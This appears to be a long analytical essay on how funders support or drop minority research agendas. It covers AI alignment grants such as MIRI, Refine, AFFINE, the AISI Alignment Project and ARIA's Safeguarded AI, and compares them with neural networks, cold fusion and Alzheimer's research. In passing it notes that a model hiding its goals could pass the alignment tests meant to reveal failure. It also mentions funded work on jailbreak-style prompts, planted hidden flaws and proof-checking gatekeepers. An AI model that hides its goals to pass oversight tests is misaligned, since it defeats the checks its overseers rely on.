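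MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with a successful fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI when research was its core work. But MIRI (2025) describes plans for communications and for policies to stop the development of superintelligence, so the gift is not evidence for or against MIRI's mathematical research.

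### What each side can conclude

People who thought the agenda weak in 2016 can point out that its own sponsors came round to much the same view. The advisers had said the agenda was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In a late 2023 poll that most MIRI researchers answered, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years. By their own estimate, they were probably working in the conditions under which the advisers thought the agenda least useful. MIRI had received $14.6 million, and its leaders ended up without much hope in either of its main research lines.

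Defenders can reply that the sponsors concluded the work would take too long, not that the theory was wrong. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about nearly every other alignment proposal, so their loss of hope in agent foundations is poor evidence that it was worse than the alternatives. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post, an employee speaking for himself called the team a success whose ideas had spread outside MIRI. The conference gives this claim some support, but many of its participants probably already liked the approach. Independent use of the ideas by others, such as machine learning theorists, would be stronger evidence.

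Neither "neglected" nor "failing" describes the agenda well. Open Philanthropy examined it more closely than funders usually examine anything, so it was not neglected in the sense of going unexamined. It also did not simply fail, since it produced at least one result that a respected outsider admired. It seems to have been slow, and whether it was too slow depends on when powerful AI arrives, which the reviewers were not especially qualified to predict.

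### Who does the judging

Few agendas get a review like MIRI's. The 2023 post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* and its comments describe more ordinary conditions. Open Philanthropy staff had told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away quickly. Another commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging about $38,000. Since small and large grants take similar effort to process, he thought a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an unknown individual could get $10,000. This is informal testimony, but hurried grantmakers plausibly go by reputation, which puts neglected agendas at a disadvantage because they have little of it.

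Choosing reviewers is another difficulty, because most qualified people belong to the majority. In 2016, Open Philanthropy and its advisers shared the intuition that safety research works best when it stays close to cutting-edge machine learning. That belief is reasonable, but MIRI disagreed with the rest of the field on this point. The adviser who knew MIRI's problems best liked the work most. He may have understood something the others missed, or people who find a problem unpromising may not spend years on it. Choosing reviewers who know an agenda well therefore biases the review in its favour, while choosing reviewers who are distant from it biases the review against it.

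In the discussion of the 2023 post, one participant made the bleaker argument that success in a field depends on what its median researcher can recognise as good, so a flood of weak work would eventually set the standard for everyone's funding. Another replied that alignment has fewer researchers than linguistics and is far from having too much money.

Research on academic grants gives some support to the worry about reviewers. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which reviewers rewarded conformity and favoured applicants from their own field. A study of the European Research Council found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias was strongest in the first round, when panel members saw only a short description and a CV, which is roughly what a hurried grantmaker sees. Reviewers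 of the same proposal often agree little, and some studies found no agreement at all.

There is less evidence that competition narrows a whole field. Schweiger and colleagues argue only that if competitive funding makes viewpoints more alike, researchers will be slower to notice shared mistakes. They also warn of the opposite error, in which scientists who have built careers on a fruitless idea go on defending it and funders keep paying. A Japanese study found that papers from competitive grants were on average more novel than papers from institutional block funding. This held for senior, high-status and male researchers, but the relationship was negative for junior, lower-status and female researchers.

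### When the funder cannot judge

This criticism of grantmakers can also be used as an argument against hedging. If a funder can't tell whether an agenda is neglected or failing, it also can't tell a good hedge from a bad one, and its money will go to whoever argues most persuasively that they have been overlooked. Someone who distrusts grantmakers' judgment should then want the funder to support only work whose results it can check.

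The case for choosing small agendas at random depends on how many of them are any good. Suppose there are 50, of which five would work if the leading approach failed, and the funder picks four at random. It has a 35% chance of picking at least one of the five. If only one of the 50 would work, the chance is 8%. Random choice is therefore a poor way to hedge when good agendas are rare, and they would become rarer if people learned that the funder doesn't check quality.

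But a funder doesn't need to find the best agenda. In the first case, if it can recognise and discard 25 of the 45 bad ones, its chance of picking at least one good one rises from 35% to 62%. Grant reviewers may be able to do about this much, since a review that Schweiger and colleagues cite suggests that they can separate good proposals from flawed ones, although they struggle to rank the best. It may therefore be sensible for a funder who wants a hedge to use expert reviewers to reject agendas with clear errors, and to give little weight to how they rank the rest.

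Some questions about a hedge are also easier to answer than whether it will work. Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about the value of MIRI's research but agreed that it would be least useful if AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. A funder could have asked forecasters how likely that was, and they wouldn't have needed a view on logical induction to answer.

A funder could also have looked at how MIRI reported on itself. Its leaders wrote that their main project had largely failed during the first year of a two-year grant, and that the theory might be at fault. A funder who can't follow the mathematics can still check whether a team has ever published a disappointment like this. If it never has, the funder will have no way of knowing whether the team's agenda is ready to replace the favoured approach if that approach fails.

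## Minority research that funders kept alive in other sciences

Some funders in other sciences have paid for research that most experts had dismissed, and the outcomes are now known. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) backed neural networks years before they worked well, and Google funded a new investigation of cold fusion. In Alzheimer's research, by contrast, critics say that funders favoured one theory and underfunded its rivals.

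### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely based on brain cells. It learns from examples by changing the strength of the connections. Most current AI systems are neural networks, but for decades most AI researchers thought the approach had failed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*.

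Minsky and Papert were right about networks with one layer, but extra layers removed the limit. The remaining problem was how to train them. Backpropagation does this by working back through the layers from the error in the network's output, changing each connection slightly to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986, although others had found the basic idea earlier, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Interest in neural networks rose in the mid-1990s, then faded again.

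In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a research programme to CIFAR, a charity that gets most of its money from Canadian governments. About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, met Mel Silverman in a Vancouver hotel. Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to approve, later said that his profession tends to question authority. He noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke, and he liked the group's ambition and its willingness to risk its reputation. CIFAR gave the programme about $10 million over ten years, probably in Canadian dollars, which is about $67,000 a year for each of the 15.

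According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, the proposal promised to study how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR did not ask for a product or a benchmark score. It did review the programme, renewing it in 2008 and 2014, and twice more since (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*). In 2005 the programme also started a week-long summer school in Toronto, with 28 participants chosen by competition. More than 2,700 people have attended it or its successors.

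By about 1992, methods that learned from data had already replaced hand-written rules in much of language processing, so popular accounts oversimplify when they say that most computer scientists in 2004 believed computers had to be programmed and couldn't learn. The doubts were about neural networks in particular, and there was evidence for those doubts. Hinton acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides for the University of Toronto, that other learning methods did better in the 1990s on the modest datasets of the time. The majority was therefore right about the neural networks it could test but wrong about what they would do with more data and faster computers.

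In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft on turning speech into text. Within months, he and two students matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image recognition competition. It did far better than every other entry, including programs that specialists had refined for years. Hinton and two other early members of the CIFAR programme, Bengio and Yann LeCun, won the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

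### How much CIFAR explains

Hinton gives CIFAR much of the credit. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, quotes him as saying in 2014 that the programme had been crucial. Farrow and Sandusky both wrote for CIFAR, which has an interest in this account, but Hinton was in a good position to know. The timing also fits, since he and his colleagues published an influential fast training method for deep networks in 2006, two years after the programme began.

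Hinton's career gives some reason for doubt. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Hinton, 2024) lists CIFAR fellowships from 1987 to 1998 and from 2004 to 2014. In between, he founded and ran the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and then returned to his professorship in Toronto. He published nine refereed journal papers from 1999 to 2003, when he had no CIFAR fellowship, and ten from 2005 to 2009, when he had one. Journal paper counts are a crude measure and leave out conference papers, where much of his work appeared, but he clearly kept working on neural networks when CIFAR was not paying him.

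Hinton had funders besides CIFAR. Canada's federal research council supported his work after he moved to Toronto. One night in the 1980s, a man from the System Development Corporation, an American company, called to offer him money for speculative research, preferably research that would either fail or take many years to succeed. That call may have saved the field, according to *The Believers*, Slashdot's summary of a magazine profile. People credit both CIFAR and this company with a rescue, so each probably contributed less than its story suggests.

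Other groups were also developing the approach. Bell Labs began using neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and its technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines by 1996, eight years before the CIFAR programme began. LeCun and Bengio both worked on that system. In the 2000s there were groups in New York, Montreal and Lugano, Switzerland. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked in Lugano, is not on Sandusky's list of the programme's early members, though LeCun and Bengio are. AlexNet also ran on graphics processors, which had become a cheap source of computing power for reasons unrelated to CIFAR.

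CIFAR's money therefore probably brought the success forward by some years and gave scattered researchers colleagues and students. It is less likely to have saved neural networks from disappearing. Succeeding a few years sooner could still have been worth far more than $10 million, considering what companies have since spent on the technology.

Some neural network researchers also found positions in psychology or engineering departments when computer science departments lost interest. In 1987 they got their own conference, now called the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI conference. In Collins's terms, they had their own attention space, so they could have readers and successors without winning one of the few places in mainstream AI.

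### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, normally needs extreme heat. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two electrochemists at the University of Utah, announced signs of fusion in a simple laboratory apparatus. They had run an electric current between pieces of palladium in water rich in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Reviewers found errors in the experiment, other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect, and US Department of Energy reviews found no evidence for it. Most scientists then stopped working on the subject.

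Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015 and spent about $10 million on it, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. The team had about 30 graduate students, postdocs and staff scientists at Google, the University of British Columbia, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They kept the collaboration private until they published *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) in *Nature*. The paper explains that they thought the scientific community might have dismissed the subject too early.

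The team wanted a reference experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat with the same result. It used calorimeters, which measure heat, because a fusion reaction should release more heat than the apparatus takes in. It also studied low-energy fusion in a tabletop device. *Cold fusion remains elusive* (Greshko, 2019) describes particles in that device with energies equivalent to more than 18 million degrees Fahrenheit (about 10 million degrees Celsius). This is far below normal fusion conditions.

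Berlinguette and colleagues found no evidence of cold fusion, but they claim new insights, as a by-product, into highly hydrided metals, metals that have absorbed a great deal of hydrogen. According to the press release, *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), the project produced nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. Google thus paid about $1.1 million for each peer-reviewed paper, which is expensive if the papers were the goal. In the release, Yet-Ming Chiang, one of the principal investigators, argues that electrochemistry can create interesting states of matter, which would be useful if they helped in the search for clean energy.

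The main product was a better-informed "no", and its value depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose that a scientist thought beforehand that cold fusion had a 1% chance of being real, and that the project had a 50% chance of finding it if it was. These figures are invented. After the negative result, the chance falls to about 0.5%:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) = 0.005

If the project had been certain to detect a real effect, finding nothing would have reduced the chance that the effect exists to zero. But Matthew Trevithick, who worked on the project at Google, pointed out that the team had not fully ruled the effect out, because in one case it couldn't create the starting conditions that the hypothesis requires.

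The physicist Frank Close replied that nobody can prove a negative in science, and that failing to exclude an idea is not a good reason to pursue it. He said he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested it this way. His objection becomes stronger each time a search fails, since supporters of any agenda can always name an untried condition. Silicon Republic reported that Google had given up, but the press release said the team was still looking for a reference experiment. Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) also reported that the scientists considered the case open.

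### Alzheimer's disease

The amyloid hypothesis holds that a protein called amyloid-beta causes Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, by forming toxic plaques between neurons. In the early 1990s scientists thought this explained the disease, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022), but there was still no cure three decades later.

Critics argue that the amyloid hypothesis lasted so long partly because its supporters controlled the money. APM Reports (2019) traces this to the 1970s, when leaders of the new US National Institute on Aging joined a few neurologists in arguing that mental decline in old age was the same disease as a rare illness of middle age. They told Congress that enough money would soon bring a cure. Genetic clues from middle-aged patients then seemed to implicate amyloid, so evidence from the rare form guided research on the common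 one.

*How an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure*, Sharon Begley's 2019 investigation for the health publication STAT, is the best-known case against the field's leaders. Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas fell outside the dominant theory. Several who had tried to start companies told her that venture capital firms and large drug makers would back only an amyloid approach. Some called the people who controlled the field "a cabal". Begley concluded that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor malicious. Its members truly believed in the hypothesis and thought, in line with the usual argument against hedging, that concentrating money on it was the surest way to an effective drug.

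Begley's interviews are good evidence that many dissenters had trouble getting funding, but weaker evidence that their ideas would have worked. She chose scientists who had stayed outside the dominant theory. Someone who tested a rival idea in 2000, found that it failed and moved to another topic would have had less reason to complain.

The results of rival drugs are a better test. Guth (2026) reviews 567 clinical trials and finds negative results in every category, including drugs aimed at amyloid, at tau (another protein that builds up in patients' brains), at inflammation, at metabolism and at the connections between neurons. If rivals had been better than amyloid but short of money, we would expect at least some to have done well. Guth blames problems that all these approaches share, such as how researchers define the disease, when they start treatment and how they measure success. Biomarker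 studies of families with an inherited form of Alzheimer's show changes in the brain 15 to 25 years before symptoms, so a trial that enrols people who already have symptoms may begin too late, whatever its drug targets.

If Guth is right, this was a correlated failure. A funder who had moved half of the amyloid money to tau and inflammation would have diversified the drugs but not the trial design. A better hedge would have been a trial that started treatment much earlier, even with an amyloid drug.

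Guth's evidence does not show that funders were blameless, since he also blames grant and editorial panels with entrenched views, regulators who keep to established paths, and companies reluctant to abandon what they had already paid for. Rivals may have failed because each had too little money or started too late, as the S-shaped curve would predict for agendas below critical mass.

Calling the amyloid trials negative is also a judgement, and some researchers and companies read them more favourably. The drug company Biogen asked the US regulator to approve a drug that dissolves amyloid after a new analysis suggested that some patients on the highest doses in one trial had benefited. Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments* quotes the geneticist John Hardy, one of the originators of the amyloid hypothesis, as saying that "it has legs, but it's limping". Begley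 and APM Reports were writing in 2019, so their accounts don't cover later trials. The evidence that funders narrowed the field is therefore stronger than the evidence that the narrowing delayed a cure.

### Why success stories prove little

People who want funders to support unpopular research often cite neural networks. They seldom mention the unpopular ideas that funders supported for ten years and led nowhere, because few people write about them. Biogen's analysis has a related weakness, since a company that divides patients into enough groups after a trial may find one that did well by luck.

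A single success is weak evidence because it would probably have happened even if very few such bets succeed. Suppose that funders have made a certain number of bets like CIFAR's, and that each had the same chance of a large success. The chance that at least one succeeded is:

| Bets made | If 0.1% succeed | If 1% succeed | If 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

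If funders made 500 bets, they would be about equally likely to have at least one famous success whether one bet in ten or one in a hundred succeeded. A famous success is therefore evidence only against much lower rates, such as one in a thousand. But at $10 million a bet, a success costs $100 million on average if one bet in ten succeeds and $1 billion if one in a hundred does. The higher figure is nearly twice what funders gave to AI safety in 2025, counting only those with a figure in Manifund's list.

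A low success rate doesn't by itself make the bets a mistake. If one success is worth tens of billions of dollars, a funder can lose 99 times and still come out ahead. The bets are justified if the successes together are worth more than all the bets cost, and more than the same money would have produced elsewhere. A fair comparison therefore has to include the majority's failures. In the 1980s, for example, mainstream AI research focused on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They attracted a lot of public money and many start-ups, and then the boom collapsed.

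*Between the Booms* can serve as a small count of this kind, since it covers several approaches that were outside the mainstream of the 1980s:

| Approach | What happened |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition from statistics instead of linguistic rules, at IBM | Statistical methods became mainstream in language research by about 1992 |
| Bayesian networks, which update beliefs as evidence arrives | Leading researchers adopted them within a few years, and Judea Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award |
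| Robots that react to their surroundings without a detailed internal model | Millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s |
| Neural networks | Marginal until the 2010s, then dominant |
| Genetic algorithms, which combine and select candidate solutions | Fashionable for a time, with no later breakthrough recorded |
| Artificial life, which simulates evolving organisms | Faded as a field, though some of the work continued in biology |

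Four of the six did well, but that is far too high to use as a success rate, because historians can only list approaches that grew large enough to leave a record. A team of three that gave up after two years would not appear. Still, the list suggests that neural networks were not the only useful hedge. A funder in 1985 who wanted protection against the failure of expert systems had several good options and didn't need to find the one that would eventually dominate.

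A proper study would start with funders' decisions instead of the outcomes. For example, a researcher could take every programme that CIFAR approved around 2004, find out what experts thought of each at the time, and follow all of them for 15 years alongside conventional grants of similar size. Including every programme matters because people remember CIFAR for neural networks, although it was also among the institutions involved in the cold fusion project, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*. Guth's review of 567 trials comes closer to a fair count because it includes failed trials, but it counts drugs, not funders' decisions.

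Alignment funders could start such a record now by writing down, for each grant to a minority agenda, what the majority thought of it and what result would count as success. Arb Research's list of inactive agendas would help them find the failures.

### What carries over to alignment

The success of neural networks was easy to see because anyone could compare AlexNet's score with the others, which gave doubters a clear reason to switch. Alignment researchers can run similar comparisons on current models, but not yet on much more capable ones. A hedge is only useful if people notice that the favoured approach has failed, and a model that had learned to hide its goals could pass the tests meant to reveal the failure.

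Current tests can also mislead. Neural networks did worse than other methods on the datasets of the 1990s, then did better on larger ones. A minority alignment agenda might likewise look weak on today's models and do better on later ones, and a favoured method might do the reverse. But supporters of any failing agenda can claim that it will succeed later. In 1992 Hinton predicted that research on artificial neural networks would "sooner or later" lead to many new applications. He was right, but he gave no date, so a funder could not have used his prediction to decide when to stop.

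A funder could instead have asked what neural networks needed to succeed. They needed data and computing power, and both were growing measurably. The same question is useful for alignment agendas. If a team needs better tools for checking proofs, or access to more capable models, a funder can track whether these are becoming available, which it can't do if the team only needs more time.

Keeping the neural network group together was also cheap, because universities employed its leading members. CIFAR's $1 million a year paid for the additional costs of working as a group, but many small alignment teams depend on grants for their salaries. At the £110,000 per researcher assumed earlier, 15 people would cost £1.65 million a year, or £16.5 million over ten years, well above what CIFAR spent. A funder could bring the cost closer to CIFAR's by supporting people who already have university posts,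 but this would exclude independent researchers, who pursue many of the smallest agendas.

The largest difference is time. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 paper on backpropagation and eight years after the CIFAR programme began. In a late 2023 poll, MIRI researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, which would put it in 2032. A programme that began in 2026 and took eight years would succeed two years later, in 2034. MIRI's researchers may be wrong, but a funder who shares their estimate can't justify a new agenda by pointing to neural networks. That funder would need an agenda that is already well advanced, or one that can produce something useful in a few years.

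Alzheimer's research is closer to alignment in how it is tested and funded. Most alignment agendas that run experiments use current language models, so they could all fail together if these models turn out to be a poor guide to later systems, just as Alzheimer's drugs with different targets may have failed because of the timing of their trials. A grantmaker who wants to hedge against this should therefore consider the evidence an agenda depends on as well as its method. Alignment also has one dominant philanthropic funder, as Alzheimer's research had a few powerful officials. If that funder is wrong about which evidence matters, the mistake could affect many agendas at once.

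The history of cold fusion gives some support for letting weak agendas end. Most scientists left the subject in 1989, but Google could still assemble a capable team 26 years later because electrochemists and physicists had kept using the necessary skills in their ordinary work. An alignment agenda whose methods are common in a neighbouring field could probably be revived in the same way. Agent foundations, for example, can draw on mathematicians and computer scientists who know logic and probability. But they would first have to learn the agenda's questions and which answers have already failed, and few people could teach them at present.

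## Choosing a form of support: incubators, open calls and institutes

A funder who wants to sustain an agenda rather than try to revive it later has to choose how to pay for it. Alignment funders have tried incubators, which bring newcomers together for a few weeks or months to develop their own ideas, and open calls, which invite anyone to propose a project. They have also paid institutes and directed programmes to pursue an agenda for several years.

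### Incubators

In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company in London, ran an incubator called Refine with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who led it, thought that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that scientists had usually solved hard problems by combining clues from many views, while lone geniuses had mattered less. He therefore thought alignment needed more people doing conceptual research, which tries to clarify the problem and propose solutions without relying mainly on experiments. But newcomers found this work hard to enter, and the few people who could mentor them mostly steered them towards existing agendas.

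Shimi chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on why alignment is hard to study, then ten weeks writing up ideas, getting comments and revising. Shimi mentored them himself. He wanted a generalist in this role because a specialist might have drawn them into an existing agenda.

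Refine paid stipends, travel and housing. At the £110,000 a year per researcher assumed earlier, five people for three months would have cost about £140,000, not counting the organiser's time. That was several times the fund's average grant, judging by the totals in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Refine failed by its own standard. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi writes that none of the five participants had produced a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Shimi also lists benefits of the program, noting that participants had published about 25 posts and that several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand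 the problem deeply.

Shimi blames the failure on three choices he made:

- He advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar to one another. He had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist.
- He should have selected harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the strain of independent research, had their own ideas, and could admit mistakes. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these.
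- He spent too little time teaching participants what others had tried and how to find holes in a proposal.

Shimi ended Refine after one cohort. A second would have needed much more work to reach the target, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected than training. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, was also growing quickly. When a commenter pointed out that MATS did not try to produce new agendas, Shimi replied that MATS would probably still cover most of Refine's value, except for reaching people with very different backgrounds.

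He had also come to doubt the aim. A programme that trains people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought this could make sense if the field had plenty of time or the organiser had no plan of their own, but he had a plan.

Five people are too few to show that incubators can't create agendas. If each participant had a 10% chance of founding one, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time, and at 20% it would still produce none about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, and there was no good reason to expect rates that high.

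Shimi also judged the result only a few weeks after the programme ended. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, a small organisation with its own mathematical approach to giving an AI system a goal. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, co-wrote the proposal for developmental interpretability. It is unclear how much Refine contributed, because two of the five participants already knew the field well when they arrived.

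The organisers of AFFINE, a 2026 seminar, have a similar diagnosis but a looser aim. They argue that funders and employers reward work that others can quickly recognise as progress, so newcomers adopt an existing framing of the problem too early. They add that AI systems are becoming good at well-specified problems, and expect that people who can find the right question will be the bottleneck.

Thirty participants spent a month together. They had 19 mentors, some of whom stayed only briefly, but learned mostly from one another. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers found that participants kept trying to guess what output was expected, and eventually told them not to do anything empirical, or anything on which they could make real progress in a month.

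A month later, participants rated AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 on average for how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These ratings are weak evidence of new agendas, since everyone at Refine also said they would highly recommend it. AFFINE's organisers admit that they can't measure what they were trying to achieve. They plan a second seminar and a fellowship for people who want to think for longer.

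AFFINE may be more useful for preserving knowledge. Two of its mentors, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, had worked on agent foundations at or with MIRI. Thirty people who have spent a month with them could pick up the subject faster than outsiders if funders needed it again. A funder could easily test this by asking next year how many of the thirty still work on the subject and whether any have taught someone else.

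### Open calls

The Alignment Project has spent far more than either incubator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, which was large by the field's standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

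UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board reviewed them. AISI funded 60 projects, which is fewer than 8% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist.

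The average award was about £450,000, enough for roughly four years of one researcher's time at £110,000 a year. The 60 awards together would pay for about 245 researcher-years. If each first application took one person a week, all 800 took about 15 years of work, which is modest by comparison. AISI asked only shortlisted applicants for full proposals, so most applicants avoided the longer task.

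None of the five criteria covers whether a project would still be useful if the leading approach failed. AISI tried to support neglected work through the research areas it invited. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, lists these areas from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Information theory, complexity theory and economics come first, and interpretability and methods for adjusting trained models come much later. One outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

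A call that covers many subjects can still favour work close to the leading approach. Many of the Alignment Project's alignment questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The project says this is because its own team and collaborators had worked most on these topics. On Dung and Mai's analysis, debate shares four of RLHF's five weaknesses. The call does leave room for smaller agendas, since its learning-theory questions mention singular learning theory, the mathematics behind developmental interpretability.

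### What the winners work on

AISI and two other institutions have described nine of the winning alignment projects in some detail. AISI presents three, Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four in Canada, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. A funder interested in hedging can sort them by how they relate to iterative alignment, the leading approach:

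| Lead researchers | Subject | Relation to the leading approach |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Scientist AI | Possible replacement |
| Bergemann and Morris, Yale and MIT | Economic rules and incentives for AI systems in use | Addition |
| Jin, Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Addition |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | A training method whose outcome is easier to predict | Changes one part |
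| Duchi, Stanford | The data needed to learn people's honest preferences | Improves it |
| Kong, Alberta | Whether more training can correct a model that misbehaves after release | Tests it |
| Jiang, Alberta | Estimating failures too rare for ordinary testing to find | Measures its failures |
| Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Basic science |
| Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system | Theory of its failure |

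Only LawZero offers a clear alternative. Its founder, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the fund's expert advisers, so the group is hardly overlooked. Surya Ganguli was not new to alignment funders either. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among those funded through an earlier Open Philanthropy call.

Institutions publicise the projects they find most impressive or easiest to explain, so these nine are not a random sample. Still, they suggest that the call's main achievement was to bring economists, statisticians and physicists into alignment research. Their ideas are often new to the field, but most would complement the leading approach rather than replace it.

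Such projects can still help a funder who hedges, because they may reveal that the favoured approach has failed. Jiang's project aims to estimate very rare failures, and Kong's examines whether developers can trust corrective training as a safeguard or need something more fundamental. A clear answer to Kong's question would show funders how much they need a rival agenda.

The grants are short. CIFAR, which supported Hinton's neural network programme for ten years, gives each of its four projects $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. If these are Canadian dollars, that is about £90,000, which is less than the assumed cost of one full-time researcher, though a professor can use it to pay a student. *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a larger grant, which pays five researchers at ELLIS Institute Tübingen to work full time for two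 years.

Grant winners can't count on being able to apply again. In February 2026, UK AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) both promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* told applicants a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Professors can return to their usual work when a grant ends, but an independent team that hired people expecting the promised round would have a serious problem.

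Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research was of similar size, with planned spending of about $40 million compared with £27 million, or about $36 million at the rate OpenAI used for its gift. Support ranged from computing credits to money for starting a new organisation. Most of the call's 21 research areas involved experiments on current language models. The list began with prompts that make a model misbehave and tests that deliberately plant a hidden flaw in a model. Theoretical work on what training tends to produce and new "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people came near the end.

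Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was broader than its 2022 predecessor, which gave $16.6 million only to projects on deep learning systems. A team with a neglected idea about current models could easily fit the 2025 call, but a team that doubted current models were a good guide to later systems could apply under only a few of its research areas. AISI's Alignment Project was more open to theory, while Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund a new organisation from the start. Nobody has yet compared what the two funders' grantees produced, and most of AISI's have had less than a year to work.

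Open calls also let funders learn about researchers they didn't know, which helps agendas that lack contacts. They help less when an agenda is neglected because reviewers dislike it, since experts still decide who wins, and a small group with an unusual method will find it hard to meet the criteria of feasibility and team ability.

### A directed programme: Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, chose one approach, a version of guaranteed-safe AI, and funded all its parts. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total.

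Under the original plan, people would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it met the specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof and block anything that failed. ARIA hoped to show that this was practical and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such checks.

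ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce the proposals, and applications. It planned to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine learning, and first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon develop most of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the proposals. When he said so, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

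ARIA then dropped a planned second call for uses in physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, although existing projects could finish. ARIA explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan had assumed the riskiest AI might not become openly available, and that events had shown this to be false. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser.

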